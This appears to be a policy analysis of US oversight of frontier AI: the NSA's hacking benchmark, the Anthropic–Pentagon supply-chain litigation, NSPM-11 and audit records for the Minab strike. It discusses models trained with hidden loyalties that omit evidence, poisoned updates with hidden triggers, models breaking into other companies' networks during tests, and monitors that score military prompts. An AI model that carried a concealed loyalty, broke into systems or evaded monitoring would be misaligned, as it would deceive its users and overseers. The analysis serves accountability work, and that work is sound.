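The NSA is a natural choice to run the test because it probably knows more about hacking than any other federal agency, but it also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency was reportedly already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In a separate June memorandum on national security AI, Trump told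 intelligence and defense agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay.

An agency's interest in using the models it tests could distort the testing in several ways. An agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low, so that more models qualify for the 30-day review. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software during the test, an intelligence service might prefer to keep the flaw for spying, while a defender would want the manufacturer to fix it. The agency might also be reluctant to recommend limits on a model it relies on. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this. The framework is supposed to contain terms on how the government may use the models, which may forbid some of these practices, but the terms are not public.

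A capable tester also needs staff. According to the Brennan Center, CISA, one of the bodies the NSA must consult, has lost a third of its employees and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump. The center also warns that a 2025 purge of the NSA's leadership could make it harder for the agency to coordinate the testing.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. The outside assessment would take extra time, but it would give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch a mistake.

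These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, so they are independent of the developers. They are much less independent of the government, because they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA's inspector general could also check the benchmark, but the defense secretary can stop such an audit.

### Who looks for loyalty to the president?

Replacing the NSA with another agency would not solve the problem of secret loyalties, where someone has trained a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests whenever it can. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raise this concern. A model that summarizes intelligence could, for example, leave out evidence against the person it was trained to favor.

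The NSA and CAISI have a strong incentive to look for a model that secretly serves its developer or a foreign government. But both belong to the executive branch, so they don't have the same incentive to look for one that favors the executive. The executive also has a lot of power over developers through military contracts, export licenses for chips and antitrust cases. A developer might therefore bias its model toward the executive without being asked, hoping for faster approval or a better contract.

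Dillingham and colleagues give no example of an American model with such a loyalty. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, so it would not be designed to find one. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on an existing case. They want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised it on science. The team would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

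In the meantime, they suggest that independent researchers test commercial models, since many officials use the same versions as everyone else. Such tests would probably catch crude political bias but miss a well-hidden loyalty. Dillingham and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which auditors searched for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors who had the model's parameters and training data found the goal, but the team that could only question the model did not.

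### Britain publishes its results

Britain's AI Security Institute, also a government body, publishes far more. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network without planting a way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

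The institute also disclosed that the task was easier because it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Readers can therefore allow for the error and expect the models to have a harder time against a company with an alert security team. If the NSA made a similar error in a classified test, the public would have no way of knowing.

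Half of the runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 or more, so a tester who stopped every run at $100 would have recorded at least half of them as failures. The same model could fall above or below a threshold depending on the tester's budget, and nobody outside knows what budget the NSA uses.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute built its network for testing, whereas the NSA may rely on flaws and tools that it has to keep secret. But the NSA could publish its budget, the number of runs and any errors without describing any of the tasks. The British report also gave the public a second opinion on OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking abilities, because the institute concluded that its results supported the rating.

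### A capability test is not an audit

Both governments are testing what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader audits, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper covers four kinds of risk: misuse by people, unintended behavior by the model, theft of the model or of user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The NSA's benchmark addresses only part of the risk of misuse.

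The difference matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three similar break-ins. All of these break-ins happened during tests. A benchmark could have shown that the models were able to break in, but an auditor would also have asked why a model under test could reach another company's computers, who was watching it, and how soon the developer noticed.

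*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore treats tests of individual models as necessary but insufficient, and proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI generally. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth were not yet feasible when the paper was published in January 2026.

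Test results also go out of date. The NSA sees a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and the company may train it further before and after release. The paper proposes attaching conditions to each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when those conditions no longer hold.

None of this requires the government to publish its hacking tasks. The paper also calls for protecting audit criteria from gaming, and it allows auditors to publish only a summary while boards and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. But it requires auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, a standard that an agency under the president would struggle to meet.

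### Promises and bills

The White House has so far preferred promises to legislation. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on September 29. Its voluntary commitments include independent audits and "robust internal controls". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as continued self-regulation.

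By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has backers in both parties, as 高 notes, but its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is the kind of license the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require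 limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluators inside a company could follow a model through training and watch how the staff use it, which is not possible in a 30-day test of a nearly finished model. But they might become too close to the people they work beside. France's surveillance commission runs the same risk when it helps design the algorithms it later judges. A regulator in the Commerce Department would still answer to the president, so the act would not give Dillingham and colleagues the outside evaluator they want.

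Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026. Less than five months later, the British institute reported that the company's newer models could reliably break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never breached.

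## Frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks

Tests before release cannot show how the armed forces will use a model. Once the developer hands over a model for use on classified networks, it cannot see how the model is used. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after disagreeing about whether a supplier may limit the military's use of its model. Because outsiders cannot see how the military uses these models, it is also hard to find out what part AI played in a missile strike that killed more than 100 children.

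### What the developer can still see

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude works on their systems. Most of the order's technical facts come from an Anthropic executive's sworn declaration, which the government did not rebut.

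Anthropic offers national security customers a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov. It gives the model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with other results, including people's. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The model does not change after approval. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests and replaces the old one.

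If the Pentagon keeps a copy of each model version and records when each was in use, an auditor can determine which model was running on a given day. That is much harder with a commercial service that a vendor updates on its own servers.

Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The commercial version has stronger safeguards that can sometimes intervene during a conversation.

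Anthropic can still influence the model's behavior through training, which may lead Claude to refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. On a classified network, the company would learn about a refusal only if the customer reported it.

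The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the company can support classified projects. But a clearance does not establish a need to know, and the court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

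Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records and have an analyst study one person's movements. With AI, it could do the same for millions of people overnight, and each search might still be legal.

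The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander facing a missile attack could hardly accept that. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

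On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation treats a company as a danger, while the act would treat it as essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

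### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

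The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government later stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

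The fear of a poisoned update has some basis, since tests with prompts can easily miss a hidden trigger. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its argument therefore supports inspecting every supplier's training data and parameters more closely, and gives the Pentagon little reason to exclude only one supplier.

The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want judges managing how the department obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the designation,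 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026).

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

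Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably rehear it.

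Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers' models by September 10 and planned to finish that month, Michael told reporters, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute, and he was probably right. Having several suppliers also helps an auditor, who can run the same task on all their models and investigate where they disagree.

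### Can a supplier enforce a limit it cannot watch?

Lin's order describes Anthropic's usage policy as a contractual limit that the company has no technical means of enforcing. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to summarize one American's travel records, then uses a script to repeat the request for a million people. Each prompt would look ordinary, so Claude would have little reason to refuse, and Anthropic could not see how many there were.

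The company might still hear about a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or a contractor. But asking questions proved risky for Anthropic, and other suppliers will have noticed. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a particular military operation, and Michael counted this against the company in his memo, even though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

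OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI said publicly that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes but had named domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as limits. It said it planned to keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety system and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic was OpenAI's rival and had just lost the Pentagon's business.

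Cleared employees could in principle notice a breach that nobody at Anthropic could have seen, but how much they noticed would depend on whether the military let them read its prompts. The law would also bar them from revealing classified details, and their employer would risk its contract by complaining. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so newer suppliers such as xAI presumably accepted this wording too.

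An auditor inside the government could do what the supplier can't, and the risk scores that Claude Gov records would help a lot. Suppose the military sends 10 million prompts in a month, and 100 of them involve a prohibited use of weapons. An auditor who picked prompts at random would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the monitor put 50 of the 100 among its 10,000 highest scores, the auditor would need to read only about 600 of those 10,000 for the same chance. The scores would not reveal the analyst with the script, whose prompts all look harmless, but a count of prompts per user would.

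The Pentagon's inspector general already has the right to see such logs, unless the defense secretary stops the audit. A contract could provide for the inspector general to check each year whether the department had kept to the agreed limits, and to tell the supplier only the answer, without revealing anything about operations.

"All lawful uses" is a harder standard to audit than a specific prohibition. The auditor would have to find out how the department's lawyers interpret the law before judging a surveillance program against it, and that interpretation may be classified. If the contract instead plainly prohibits building profiles of Americans in bulk, the auditor can look for the profiles.

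### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

The White House made its position in the dispute official policy in June 2026 with NSPM-11, which replaced the October 2024 memorandum and its accompanying framework.

| | October 2024 memorandum and framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses | None required in the text |
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights | No detailed list, but agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance |
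| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard | An agency head may keep a supplier that the policy would otherwise exclude, for up to a year |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use | Standard test methods due within 120 days |
| Reporting | Inventories went to the president's national security adviser | Supplier exceptions go to two White House advisers within 30 days, and a later policy sets other requirements |
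| Outside auditors | No role | No role |

The entries on waivers show how the priorities changed. Officials needed a waiver under the old framework to use AI without a required safeguard, whereas under NSPM-11 they need one to keep working with a company that has repeatedly violated the policy.

The memorandum left many details to later documents. The governance policy was due by September 3 and should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The test methods were due by October 3, and the White House wants to publish them "where appropriate". Published methods would give auditors a standard to apply, even if the results stayed secret.

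Some of the new provisions could help auditors. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines to include the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes. A system without usable logs would fail that requirement. The memorandum also orders a reserve of AI experts from outside the government, who could advise an inspector general, though it doesn't assign them that task. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, so it does not order agencies to investigate failures.

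The rule that no company may be able to prevent the use of a system is clearly aimed at switches that let a vendor turn the system off. Anthropic says it never had such a switch on deployed models. But an official could also apply the rule to a model that the vendor has trained to refuse certain tasks. That would be a problem because such refusals are the only limit that still works once the developer can no longer see how the model is used.

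Supporters see the memorandum as a way to get better tools to soldiers and analysts quickly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises robust and controllable systems with clear lines of accountability, and OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* argues that it will help the United States compete with other countries. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. EPIC argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

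NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. The update also matters to the dispute with Anthropic because, under an "all lawful uses" contract, department policy provides much of the restraint that the company's own limit used to provide, and the department can rewrite its policy without asking the supplier.

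The supporters have a point about speed, since soldiers with outdated software may also make deadly mistakes. But faster adoption makes it more important to know how a system performs, and the memorandum gives that job to the agencies that use the system.

### The strike on Minab

On February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's ban on Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That day, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026).

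The role of AI is much less certain. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Bloomberg's account of the causes relies on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline goes too far, since AI was only one of several causes the officials named.

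Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision, though he was not reporting a finding.

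The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The newspaper calls the investigation independent, but the Pentagon controls whether the public sees the results. The newspaper also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

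The inspector general finished the classified evaluation of Maven in the same month as the strike, and GAO's October report dealt mainly with management, so neither can settle what happened at Minab.

### Which records would settle it

An auditor would want to know whether the intelligence was wrong, the software misjudged correct intelligence, or the people in charge failed to check. All three may have happened at once. The following records would help tell them apart.

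| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The site's database entry, with its source and last update | Whether the military already had the building listed as a target |
| The images Maven used, with the dates they were taken | Whether anyone could have seen a school in them |
| A copy of the software and model, with the exact input | Whether Maven would make the same recommendation again |
| What the operator's screen displayed | Whether Maven gave a warning or hid its uncertainty |
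| Times and names for each review and approval | Who checked the target, and for how long |
| Messages from analysts about the site | Whether anyone had raised a doubt |

With these records, the auditor could repeat the recommendation twice, first with the original input and then with current images and a current database entry in place of the old ones. If Maven recommended the school only in the first run, old intelligence would be the likely cause. If it did so in both, the software would have a serious fault of its own. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should repeat both runs many times.

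Even if old intelligence was the cause, the software may also have contributed. A careful analyst would notice that an image was several years old and ask for a new one. If Maven presented the target without the image's date, it left out the information that would have prompted that request.

Human error is harder to judge from a single case. According to Newsweek, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The approval times would show how long anyone spent on the school, but this average does not, because many teams may have worked at the same time.

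The auditor could also ask experienced analysts to review a random sample of the day's recommendations without time pressure. Suppose officers rejected 5 of 1,000 recommendations, but the analysts would have rejected 8 percent of the sample. Then about 80 of the 1,000 were probably bad, and the officers let roughly 75 of them through. That would suggest checking was failing across the whole operation, which blaming one officer would not fix.

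Some of this evidence may already be gone. Michael said in September that all work on Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. If the Pentagon did not keep the version that was running in February, nobody can reproduce the recommendation. Anthropic may still have a copy of the model, but it does not have the military's input.

The auditor would also need a rule to judge the strike against. The 2024 framework prohibited using AI to estimate whether civilians were present or how many a strike would kill or injure, unless the system was rigorously tested and supervised by trained staff. The framework was still formally in force in February. If Maven made such an estimate at Minab, an auditor could check whether the Pentagon had followed that rule. For strikes since June, the auditor would have to use the laws of war and whatever the Pentagon's current policies require.

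### A bill that would require the logs

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2, three days before Trump signed NSPM-11. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee, and it does not appear to have gone any further.

The bill covers AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, among other high-risk uses. Before the military could deploy such a system, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it realistically and documented its known weaknesses. The system would also need logs good enough for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The defense secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category of system, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

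Each system would need a clearly identified person, or chain of people, responsible for decisions. Those people would need training in how the system fails, and the authority and practical ability to stop it. An auditor investigating Minab under such a law would know from the start whom to question.

The bill would also write limits similar to Anthropic's into law. It would prohibit the department from using AI to track or score Americans inside the United States, with exceptions for cybersecurity, specific threats to the military and people who consent. It would ban most autonomous weapons but allow some defensive ones, such as systems that intercept missiles. These limits would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon chose, and no company would have to risk its contract to defend them.

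Suppliers of frontier models would have to report theft of a model or tampering with its training data within 72 hours, and newly discovered dangerous behavior within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the committees. This would help with problems that a company finds in its own laboratory, but a company could not report what happens on the battlefield if it cannot see the military's prompts.

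The reporting rules might also miss a case like Minab. If Maven recommended the school as a target because of outdated data, the model may have worked as its developer intended. No one would have stolen it or tampered with it, so the strike might be reportable only if the defense secretary decided it was.

The requirement to keep logs would be more useful, because it applies whether or not anyone has recognized a failure. But the official who decides whether the logs are good enough works for the department that would have to hand them over.
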